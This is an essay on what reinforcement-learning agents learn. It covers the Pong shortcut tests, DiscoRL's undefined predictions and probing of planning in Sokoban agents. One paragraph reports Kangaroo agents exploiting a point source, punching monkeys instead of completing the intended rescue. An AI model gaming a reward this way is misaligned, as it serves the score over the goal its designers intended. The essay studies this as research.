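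IMPALA, a system that learns from many copies of a game in parallel, saw its score fall only from 9 to 6. So an agent that learns from pixels does not have to depend on the shortcut this heavily, although IMPALA was also the weaker player in the original game.

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their own agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects before training. The repaired agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for agents that had the opponent on the list, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible, so the ball was enough to play well. A more direct test of the shortcut would be to place the opponent's paddle at a chosen height and see whether the agent's paddle followed.

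### Making the games easier

To find out whether Pong was a special case, Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a tool for altering Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari edits the console's memory while a game is running. For instance, it freezes the opponent in Pong whenever the ball is heading for the agent. It detects this from the ball's horizontal speed in memory, then overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous value. The tool offers more than 224 variations across 33 games.

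Most of these variations are meant to make a game easier. An agent might do badly on a harder game simply because it is harder, but that can't explain why it does badly on an easier one. Blüml and colleagues count a change as a simplification if people do at least as well after it as before.

The researchers tested agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games, and recruited people online to play 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered game for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, or about eight or nine per game.

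The table shows some of the scores, with the original game first and the altered game second:

| Change to the game | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent freezes | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Space Invaders: bunkers move three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
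| Frostbite: the ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play, $R$, from each score, $M$:

$$\text{change}=\frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

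By this measure, DQN lost 86% of its performance in Pong, while people gained 55%. People improved clearly on 13 of the 15 games, but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and noticeably worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA held up best among the standard agents, yet it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Bowling appears to be one of those ten. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, but the score for random play rose more, from 63 to 90.

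Freeway is perhaps the most striking case. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. When all the cars stopped, people's average score rose from 17.7 to 35.8. The score of C51, a relative of DQN, fell from 32 to 0, and PPO's fell from 31 to about 8. IMPALA's score rose slightly.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive objects as input. One receives a blank screen with a plain block in place of each object. It scored 259 in ordinary Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball, while PPO on ordinary images fell from 391 to 4. SCoBots, another of these agents, lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. But the object-based agents also mostly did badly when a change affected how a game worked and not just how it looked. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, they all scored zero.

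The comparison with people has several problems. People always played the altered game last, after nearly half an hour of practice. They could go on learning while they played it, but the agents' weights were fixed. On the sample instruction page for Freeway, players are even told that all the cars have stopped. The groups were also small. In Pong, the 95% confidence intervals for people ran from −18 to −10 before the change and from −17 to −6 after it, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

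None of this explains why the agents did so much worse. But the change scores measure only how much performance changed, so an agent could drop a lot and still score well. Even after losing three-quarters of its performance in Breakout, IMPALA scored about seven times as much as people. In Pong with the frozen opponent, DQN scored only a few points lower than people.

### Only a correlation?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. On this reading, the Pong agent has no concept of the ball and has only learned a correlation. The result with the frozen opponent is good evidence that the agent does not track the ball's height independently of the opponent's paddle.

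However, learning a correlation can't be the whole problem, because DQN learns everything from correlations with reward. The Pong agent uses the opponent's paddle consistently throughout the ordinary game, as a concept requires, and fails only in situations absent from training. Whether it has a concept therefore depends partly on which situations we require the concept to cover.

A low score also doesn't always mean that an agent lacks a concept. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. Their agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch. Removing the monkeys makes the game easier only for a player trying to reach the joey. An agent that has learned to punch them loses its source of points, even if it represents the monkeys, the ladders and the joey perfectly. When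 Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, their agents completed the level.

The results in Breakout are more mixed. Turning the paddle and ball red ruined DQN's play, but with all the bricks red, its score went from 123 to 144. PPO showed the same pattern. If these agents had memorised whole screens, red bricks should have hurt them too. They seem to have learned to ignore the colour of the bricks but not the colour of the ball. However, one other agent related to DQN lost more than half its score when the bricks changed colour.

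### An accurate concept of a smaller world?

A more generous reading is that the agent's concept is accurate for the narrower world it was trained in. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle and the ball are almost always at the same height, so an agent that follows the paddle rarely goes wrong and has little reason to distinguish the two. It never encountered a motionless opponent in training, just as the Freeway agent never encountered a stopped car.

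This reading fits Pong, but it could be used to excuse any failure, because we could always say that the agent was right about some smaller world in which it would not have failed. To avoid this, researchers have to say in advance which changes will take the agent outside its world. They can do so for Pong. If the agent depends on the opponent's paddle, freezing the paddle should hurt its performance and leaving the paddle out of training should fix the problem, and both predictions came true.

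It is much harder to say what DQN could have gotten right about Space Invaders if moving the bunkers by three pixels cuts its performance by nine-tenths. Perhaps it uses the bunkers as landmarks for aiming, but this is a guess. Moving the bunkers and the aliens separately would test it.

### What people bring to a game

People who play Freeway already know what a car is and that a parked one won't run them over, so they could succeed on the altered games because of concepts they had before they saw an Atari game.

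Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such knowledge helps players. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They made versions that changed how things looked but kept the same layout and rules. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

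| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
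| All these cues about objects removed | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. In the version without object cues, people moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, and many who finished said they had to memorise the game to do it.

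Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on a smaller version of the game, since the full one was too hard for it. Removing the meaning of the objects, or hiding them among decoys, made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed almost twice as many actions when things of the same kind no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike.

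These results make the comparison in HackAtari look rather uneven, because people brought a lifetime of experience to it and the agents had seen only one game. But Dubey and colleagues measured how quickly people learn an unfamiliar game, not how well they cope when a familiar one changes. To test whether prior experience also helps people cope with changes, researchers could teach them a version of Freeway with plain blocks instead of cars, and then stop the blocks. If those players also did badly, the human advantage would come largely from knowing about cars. If they adapted easily, people would seem to learn something more general from the game itself.

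Familiar concepts can also mislead people. Dubey and colleagues made a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in empty space. The 30 human players assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

I think prior knowledge probably explains much of the gap between people and agents, but that doesn't show that the Pong agent has a concept of the ball.

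 People's experience explains why they recover so easily, while the frozen opponent shows what the agent was relying on.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Some networks rely on cues that people can't see, unlike the opponent's paddle in Pong. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, which learn from labelled pictures rather than from reward. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer with great confidence. In a well-known example, a classifier labelled an altered picture of a panda a "gibbon". Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many at first thought the mistakes were quirks of training.

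Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these mistakes come from real patterns in the data. They define a feature $f$ as any function that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\geq\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most damaging small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

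$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma>0$$

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but not robust. Ordinary training still rewards a classifier for using it.

To show that such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see wrong labels, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

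In a stricter version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label. All the dogs might be labeled "cat", for example. Whatever the new classifier learned from the visible dog would then lead it to wrong answers in the test. It was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for ordinary pictures.

Not all adversarial examples exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not, and that a new classifier cannot learn to recognise ordinary pictures from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights. Testing whether a second network can learn from the examples is therefore a practical way to tell useful features from errors.

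In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that the features are predictive but asks whether they are real. He compares the problem to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that date fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", so we cannot tell from the observations alone which to expect afterwards. Pong contains a small version of the puzzle. Ordinary games fit "go where the ball is" and "go where the opponent's paddle is" almost equally well, and the two rules lead to clearly different moves only when someone edits the game.

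W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution has given us a sense of similarity that favours properties like green, because noticing them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this gives us a practical reason to trust familiar properties, but does not show that unfamiliar ones are useless. Quine also expected mature sciences to stop relying on our inborn sense of similarity. If a network could predict how proteins fold from features that no person can grasp, a follower of Quine might have to welcome those features.

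Buckner worries that some of these features may be artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph, which was not in the scene itself. He argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can decide which of a network's unfamiliar features belong in science. Predictive success alone cannot settle this, because artefacts can also be predictive, as when a flare helps us work out where the sun was.

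### When an unfamiliar representation is an improvement

The invisible features in pictures help classifiers label them accurately. When Ilyas and colleagues removed these features from the training pictures, classifiers became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. A classifier that uses the features picks up patterns in the data that people don't see, but a tiny change to a picture can alter those features and cause a mistake. Whether this classifier is better than one trained without the features depends on whether anyone is going to make such changes.

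The Pong shortcut did not help in the ordinary game, where agents that could use the opponent's paddle did no better than those that could not, and it failed when the opponent disappeared. Although the strategy was unusual, it relied on a concept every player already has, the opponent's paddle. To improve on our concepts, an agent's representation would have to help it, or another learner, do something that our concepts do not, and keep helping when the game changes.

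## A learning rule whose predictions nobody defined

DQN's outputs estimate action values because its update rule trains them to, so its designers had settled what the outputs mean before training began. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues make the general point in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* that the objective an algorithm optimises "defines its semantics".

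A team at Google DeepMind has since stopped defining some of these meanings in advance. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the team's method, DiscoRL, which uses a machine search to find the update rule itself. The search also determines what some of the agents' predictions come to mean. DiscoRL therefore tests the stricter reading of the code vocabulary, which requires an agent to learn to predict a quantity nobody had defined.

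### The agent's loss

A DiscoRL agent has five kinds of output:

| Output | Depends on | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | the situation | the policy, a probability for each action |
| $y(s)$ | the situation | none assigned |
| $z(s,a)$ | the situation and an action | none assigned |
| $q(s,a)$ | the situation and an action | the ordinary action value |
| $p(s,a)$ | the situation and an action | an extra prediction of the policy |

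The undefined predictions are lists of numbers. According to Luo's *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), each list has 600 numbers in Disco103, the version that DeepMind released.

A second network, the meta-network, replaces the formula that gave DQN its targets. It reads a short stretch of play, starting from the end, so that later events can affect the targets for earlier moments. Its input consists of the agent's own outputs, the rewards and the signals that an episode has ended. From these it computes a target for the policy and for each undefined prediction, written $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* article, gives a simplified version of the agent's loss, which amounts to this:

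$$\text{loss}=D(\hat y,y)+D(\hat z,z)+D(\hat\pi,\pi)+L_{q,p}$$

The program averages this sum over the agent's experience. The last term, $L_{q,p}$, covers the action value and the extra prediction of the policy. $D$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D(P,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a prediction has only two entries, the target is (0.5, 0.5), and the agent outputs (0.9, 0.1). The divergence is about 0.51. If an update moves the output to (0.6, 0.4), the divergence falls to about 0.02. The agent can reduce this loss without anyone knowing what the two entries stand for.

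In one sense the predictions have an exact definition, because anyone who has the meta-network can compute the targets. But nobody wrote that definition or could have written it in advance. The network has 754,778 adjustable numbers, according to Asystemoffields in *disco-103*, a conversion of the released rule to another software framework.

### How the meta-network learns

Training has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent plays, the meta-network supplies targets, and the agent's weights change to reduce the loss. The outer loop changes the meta-network. Its weights are random at first, so its first targets are arbitrary and don't help the agents learn anything useful.

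A large population of agents shares one meta-network, and each agent plays its own game. After the agents have made some updates, the program estimates how much reward they now earn and works out how a small change to the meta-network would have altered that amount. With $\eta$ for the meta-network's weights, $\theta$ for an agent's weights and $J$ for the reward, the calculation for one agent is

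$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\eta}\approx\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\eta}\cdot\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor on the right describes how the rule affects the agent's weights, and the second describes how those weights affect the reward. The program averages the result over the agents.

In a toy version, the agent has one weight, currently 2, and the rule sets one target, 5. Each update moves the weight a tenth of the way to the target, so the next update moves it to 2.3. Raising the target by 1 would raise the new weight by 0.1. If each extra unit of weight added 4 points to the agent's score, raising the target by 1 would add about 0.4 points, so the outer loop raises the target. This calculation doesn't depend on whether 5 is a correct estimate of anything.

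In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) calls the meta-network a teacher, which is apt if we imagine a teacher judged only by how well the pupils do later. The outer loop favours a target because agents trained on it later earned more reward. Even calling $y$ and $z$ "predictions" therefore requires justification, in McDermott's sense, because a target might help an agent learn without forecasting anything.

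For the first version, Disco57, the researchers trained 128 agents on 57 Atari games, using 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips for 64 hours. They then froze the meta-network, which made the learning rule as fixed as DQN's formula, and used it to train new agents from random weights.

### The 2020 precursor

Some of the same researchers had built a simpler system five years earlier. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), whose agents output a policy and a list of 30 numbers with no predefined meaning. The agents had no value output, so any substitute for one had to come from the search for a learning rule.

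The search used 15 small environments. In some, the agent moved around a grid and collected objects that gave positive or negative rewards. In others, its first action determined a reward that came only at the end of the episode. The agents updated their weights every 20 steps, and most episodes lasted between 20 and 2,000 steps. A good rule therefore had to carry information about reward across many updates.

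To find out what the 30 numbers represented, the researchers fixed an agent's policy in a new grid and let the rule update only the predictions. Some of the numbers became large near rewarding objects, and this increase then spread to neighbouring squares, much as it does with values. A small network trained to read the true values from the 30 numbers did almost as well on unseen grids as standard value learning. In this case, the rule had largely rediscovered value, even though the concept was not built into it.

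The predictions also contained more than a single value. The rule had worked with a discount of 0.995, but the small network could also recover the values for discounts down to 0.9, which would be impossible from one number per situation. With a discount of 0.995, a reward of 1 in ten steps and a reward of 1.57 in a hundred steps are both worth about 0.95 now. With a discount of 0.9, the first is worth 0.35 and the second almost nothing. "Values over several horizons" therefore describes the predictions more completely than "value", but both descriptions use terms that researchers already had.

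Ordinary value learning is guaranteed to converge to the expected future reward in small worlds like these. LPG has no such guarantee, and its predictions could have drifted forever. But predictions that Oh and colleagues started from two different random settings converged to almost the same numbers. This convergence is a modest but necessary condition for the predictions to mean anything, because numbers that depended mainly on where they started would carry little information about the grid.

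The researchers also ran the search with an ordinary value function supplied, so it only had to find the rule for changing the policy. This version was easier to train but performed much worse than LPG on most of the training environments, so letting the search determine what to predict helped, at least in those environments.

### Scores and transfer

LPG was learned in toy worlds, but agents that used it outscored people on 14 Atari games. Overall, it still performed worse than the human-designed A2C. DiscoRL kept the undefined predictions, added the action-value output, and searched for its learning rule on the Atari games themselves.

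Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 across Atari games, higher than any earlier published rule. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human reference player gets 1. The interquartile mean, which researchers often use to summarise Atari results, leaves out the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest, so a few enormous scores can't dominate. Disco57 also needed less running time than MuZero, a strong DeepMind system that learns a model of the game and plans with it.

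The search had tuned Disco57 on the same 57 games, so its results on other games are better evidence that the rule is general. On ProcGen, a set of games whose levels a program generates, Disco57 beat the published methods Oh and colleagues compared it with. It also came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition in NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, without the special rewards or hand-made subtasks that designers often add. The meta-network never receives an image, which helps explain how one rule can work in games that look so different.

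For Disco103, the researchers added ProcGen and DMLab-30, a collection of tasks in three-dimensional rooms, bringing the total to 103 environments. Disco103 performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. A rule discovered on toy grid worlds was much weaker. The richness of the environments evidently matters, so the people who choose them have a large influence on what the search can find.

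The best Atari rule emerged after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as three ordinary full-length experiments use. That is a small effort compared with years of human research, though the total across 57 games is about 34 billion steps.

Gaspard's follow-up partly removed people's choice of games from the process by replacing the human-designed games with sixteen whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. Each new game consists of 32 numbers that change with every action and a reward computed from them, with no balls, enemies or goals. After about 225 million steps, the resulting rule trained agents better than an untrained rule did on all 26 test games, six of which people had designed. DQN still did better than the learned rule on most of the games, including all six human-designed ones.

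Disco103 looks less impressive in the same tests. Gaspard trained small agents for 4 million steps. In the four Atari games, the agents received the console's memory instead of the screen, and in the other two tasks they received a few numbers describing the situation. DQN beat Disco103 on four of these six human-designed tasks. Disco103 averaged 1.6 points in Breakout to DQN's 9.2, but 874 to DQN's 409 in Q*bert. Luo trained 30 agents on full Atari Pong with Disco103 and a limited budget, and none improved by even two points. These small experiments show that the rule's advantage depends on the conditions. They do not contradict the *Nature* results, which came from much larger agents and far more play.

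### What the undefined predictions contribute

Performance fell when Oh and colleagues removed the undefined predictions from DiscoRL, so these predictions help. The meta-network might use the information in them to set better targets, or training the agent to make them might improve the network that also computes the policy.

The researchers have evidence for the first explanation. When they disturbed an agent's predictions at later moments, the targets that the meta-network set for earlier moments changed considerably. Q-learning also uses a later estimate to correct an earlier one, but a person wrote its formula, whereas DiscoRL's search found a way to make such corrections with quantities that nobody had defined.

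A result in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) makes the second explanation plausible too. Luo and Li used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. When they switched off the loss for the extra predictions, the agents' policies settled too early on a few actions. They argue that training on the predictions works partly by slowing this narrowing, even when the predictions carry little information.

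Their support for that last part is weak. They report that the predictions were almost uniform over 600 categories, with an entropy of 8.485 nats, but the maximum entropy for 600 categories is $\ln 600\approx 6.4$ nats. They also describe the predictions as forecasts of values and observations, but DeepMind's researchers never assigned them that meaning. The effect of switching off the loss does not depend on either claim, and it is a reason not to treat every benefit of the predictions as evidence of a new concept.

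### What the predictions track

In Disco57, the undefined predictions often jumped shortly before something important happened, such as a large reward or a change in how decided the policy was. Researchers measure decidedness by the policy's entropy:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

An agent that gives two actions equal probability has an entropy of 0.69, and an agent that gives 99% probability to one of them has an entropy of 0.06.

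A jump before a reward would not distinguish these predictions from a value function, since value also rises when reward is near. Oh and colleagues therefore compared the agent's outputs, and found that large upcoming rewards and the policy's future entropy were easier to predict from the undefined outputs than from the policy or the values. The undefined outputs also responded to different parts of the screen than the policy and the values did.

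The first of these results is more informative. Differences in which regions matter are hard to interpret, as the maps of the Breakout tunnel showed, but there is a clear reason why value would not reveal a coming large reward. Ignoring discounting, ten rewards of 1 have the same value as a single reward of 10. Value is also an expected amount, so a one-in-ten chance of 100 points has the same value as a certain 10.

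This difference probably comes partly from how people arranged the outputs. LPG had no separate output for value, so it had to use its undefined predictions to represent value. DiscoRL's designers supplied an action-value output, which left $y$ and $z$ free for other information.

It is also unclear how far the findings extend. Luo points out that the analysis of meanings covers Disco57 but not the stronger Disco103. We also can't tell from the convergence of LPG's predictions under one rule whether two separate searches would find rules with similar predictions. If repeated searches from different random starts kept finding predictions of future entropy, that would suggest they are useful in general and not an accident of one run.

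### A memory that tracks the size of rewards

The Disco103 rule contains another quantity with no assigned meaning, a memory that persists across updates throughout an agent's training. Luo investigated this memory by changing it.

Luo used Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, and multiplied every reward by a constant. This changes the size of the numbers the rule receives but not the best way to play. On a scale where perfect play scores 1, agents trained with the normal rule scored at least 0.8 for every multiplier from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, agents reached that level only for multipliers from 1 to 1,000.

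Luo then moved memories between agents. New agents trained with the smallest rewards scored 0.93 when Luo fixed their memory at a state taken from an agent that had learned with equally small rewards. They scored 0.02 with a memory from an agent that had learned with the largest rewards and 0.44 with a random memory, so inserting a foreign memory explains only part of the drop. The memory evidently carries information about the size of rewards, and the rule uses it.

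The results were noisy. In this second set of runs, agents with a normal memory averaged only 0.68 at the smallest scale. In a simplified Breakout, resetting the memory did not narrow the range of reward sizes the rule could handle. Still, the description "reward size" correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps the memory. Nobody has tested the descriptions of $y$ and $z$ this way. Disturbing the predictions shows that the rule uses them, but not that it uses them as signs of a large reward or an undecided policy.

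### Whether familiar words leave anything over

Oh and colleagues say that the discovered predictions capture "novel semantics". The obvious objection is that they explain these meanings in words every researcher in the field knows, such as "large reward" and "policy entropy". Researchers had also already used both ideas in their own rules. Distributional methods predict the whole range of possible future rewards, not just the average, and soft actor-critic, a popular method from 2018, includes the policy's future entropy in the value it estimates.

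This objection holds for the part of the predictions that researchers have described, but it doesn't show how large that part is. A list of 600 numbers that helps to predict future entropy may also contain a lot of other information, just as a doctor's notes may help to predict the length of a hospital stay without being about that. Researchers can test only for quantities they think of, so the two familiar descriptions may reflect the choice of tests as much as the content of the predictions.

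One could measure how much the descriptions leave out by replacing $y$ and $z$ with hand-written predictions of large rewards and future entropy, and then running the search again so that the meta-network could adapt to them. If $S$ is the average score of the resulting agents, the share of the benefit that the familiar terms account for is

$$\frac{S_{\text{hand-written}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{discovered}}-S_{\text{none}}}$$

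A result near 1 would mean that the two descriptions cover nearly everything useful in the predictions. A low result would be more interesting, but it would not prove that the rest was beyond human vocabulary. LPG's predictions, for example, contained more than "value", and the remainder turned out to be values over shorter horizons.

Even if people can translate a machine's discovery completely, it may still be new to the field, because a new idea can be easy to write down once someone has understood it. Luo mentions Discovered Policy Optimisation, a method that Chris Lu and colleagues published in 2022. They analysed a rule that a machine had learned and wrote the update as a formula in ordinary mathematical symbols.

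There is therefore a good case that DiscoRL went beyond its own code. Its programmers never specified that any output should carry information about future entropy, so Lovelace's objection does not cover that result. The evidence does not show that DiscoRL went beyond what reinforcement-learning researchers could already express, and the parts they have described so far are close to ideas they already had.

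People also set the limits of the search by choosing the reward, the policy, the action-value output, the network designs, the form of the loss and the method for improving the rule. Fodor would point out that the agent could express all its predictions from the start, and Samuel would point out that they all serve a score that people chose. The meta-network receives no screens as input, so it cannot set the next screen as a prediction target. Information about a ball or a paddle can affect its targets only through the rewards, the end-of-episode signals and the agent's own outputs.

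## Sokoban agents that plan although no planner was written

DiscoRL's search found predictions that nobody had defined. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce a procedure that nobody wrote. The best-studied example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and this may not be obvious until many moves later.

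The traditional way to handle such a problem is to give a program a model of the game, which predicts what each move would do, and a search procedure that tries out sequences of moves in the model. AlphaZero's programmers, for example, wrote its search by hand. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a "model-free" training method, like DQN's, and gave their network neither a model nor a search procedure. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost a fraction of a point with every step.

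They named their network DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers. Each layer keeps a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Small filters update each square's numbers from those of the squares around it. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. The memory then carries over to the next move.

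After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99% of the test levels. An earlier agent designed to simulate possible futures solved 84%, and a network built to mirror a standard planning method solved 56%. But a large network of a type common in image recognition solved 96%, so a high score alone is weak evidence of planning.

A better clue that the agent plans is that extra computing time helped it. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels, so that the network could keep computing on an unchanged board. The agent then solved about 5% more of those levels. A network without memory would gain nothing from receiving the same image again.

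Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. The question is reasonable, but a large stock of learned habits might produce the same behaviour as planning, and researchers could tell the two apart only by examining the network's internal activity.

### Two concepts for every square

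In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent they had trained. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition omits the usual requirement of an explicit model.

They then guessed which concepts such an agent would need. Since a push affects only nearby squares, they expected a plan made up of small facts about single squares, and they proposed two concepts:

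- **Agent approach direction:** from which side will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
- **Box push direction:** in which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a board only after the episode ended. That makes these concepts a harder test than the ball in Breakout, whose position is already in the image.

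A linear probe read the 32 numbers that one layer held for a square and predicted one of the five values. It had only 160 weights, five for each number, which is too few to work out a route. For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the board as the agent received it. The probes on the network's activity did far better, and they improved very little when they could also read the eight surrounding squares. The network therefore keeps most of the information about a square's future at that square.

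### How the plan forms

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board after each tick, so they could watch routes develop. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the pieces met. Several routes often grew during the same tick, whereas standard planning algorithms extend one at a time.

The routes also changed. In one level, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor to a target, but pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two boxes began with routes to the same target, and one route later switched to a free target. When the researchers added a wall partway through a level, the arrows shifted to go around it.

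The researchers chose these examples, mostly from levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see. But they also held the agent still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and found that the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over those ticks.

A further test used levels with a corridor that had one box and target at its entrance and another pair at its far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to reach that rate when it was 14 squares long.

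The small filters pass information slowly between distant squares whatever that information is about, so the delay alone doesn't prove planning. The arrows are stronger evidence because they extended backward from the far end of the corridor, and the planned first push changed once they reached the entrance.

Training might favour an agent that takes extra time if that time helps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI (2024) found that their DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five moves, and making the agent stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of those early circles. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of steps standing still, the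 agent then followed its original route for 30 moves or more in at least 60% of levels. To explain the circling, which the researchers call deliberate, it is enough that agents that delayed risky pushes solved more levels and training therefore strengthened the habit.

### Writing a different plan into the network

To find out whether the arrows affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then used the method that had worked on Othello-GPT and added the probe's direction for a chosen value to the activity at a square. They wrote "never" onto the short route and an arrow onto the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if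 the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar strength.

| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same, random directions | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

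The random edits succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely from one set of directions to another, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the short route. The gap is still large, especially in the third layer. When the researchers read the arrows again after an edit, the rest of the plan had changed to fit the new route.

In FAR.AI's 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on about 24,000 moves from difficult standard levels, with weaker results. Changing a box's arrow changed the push as intended 49.3% of the time on average, and changing the agent's own arrow worked only 7.1% of the time. The box edits often failed when the new push would have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. The represented plan clearly influences the agent, but in ordinary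 play it competes with other information in the network.

### The channels that carry the paths

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then studied how the network builds the plan. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square. Each of those numbers belongs to a different channel, which holds one number for every square on the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

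The researchers found 20 channels that each track future box pushes in one direction, and 10 that do the same for the agent's own steps. High activity in a "box right" channel at a square means a box there will move right. Another 29 channels combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the rest, 8 mainly mark objects such as targets, 8 carry the next move to the output, and 21 have no clear meaning.

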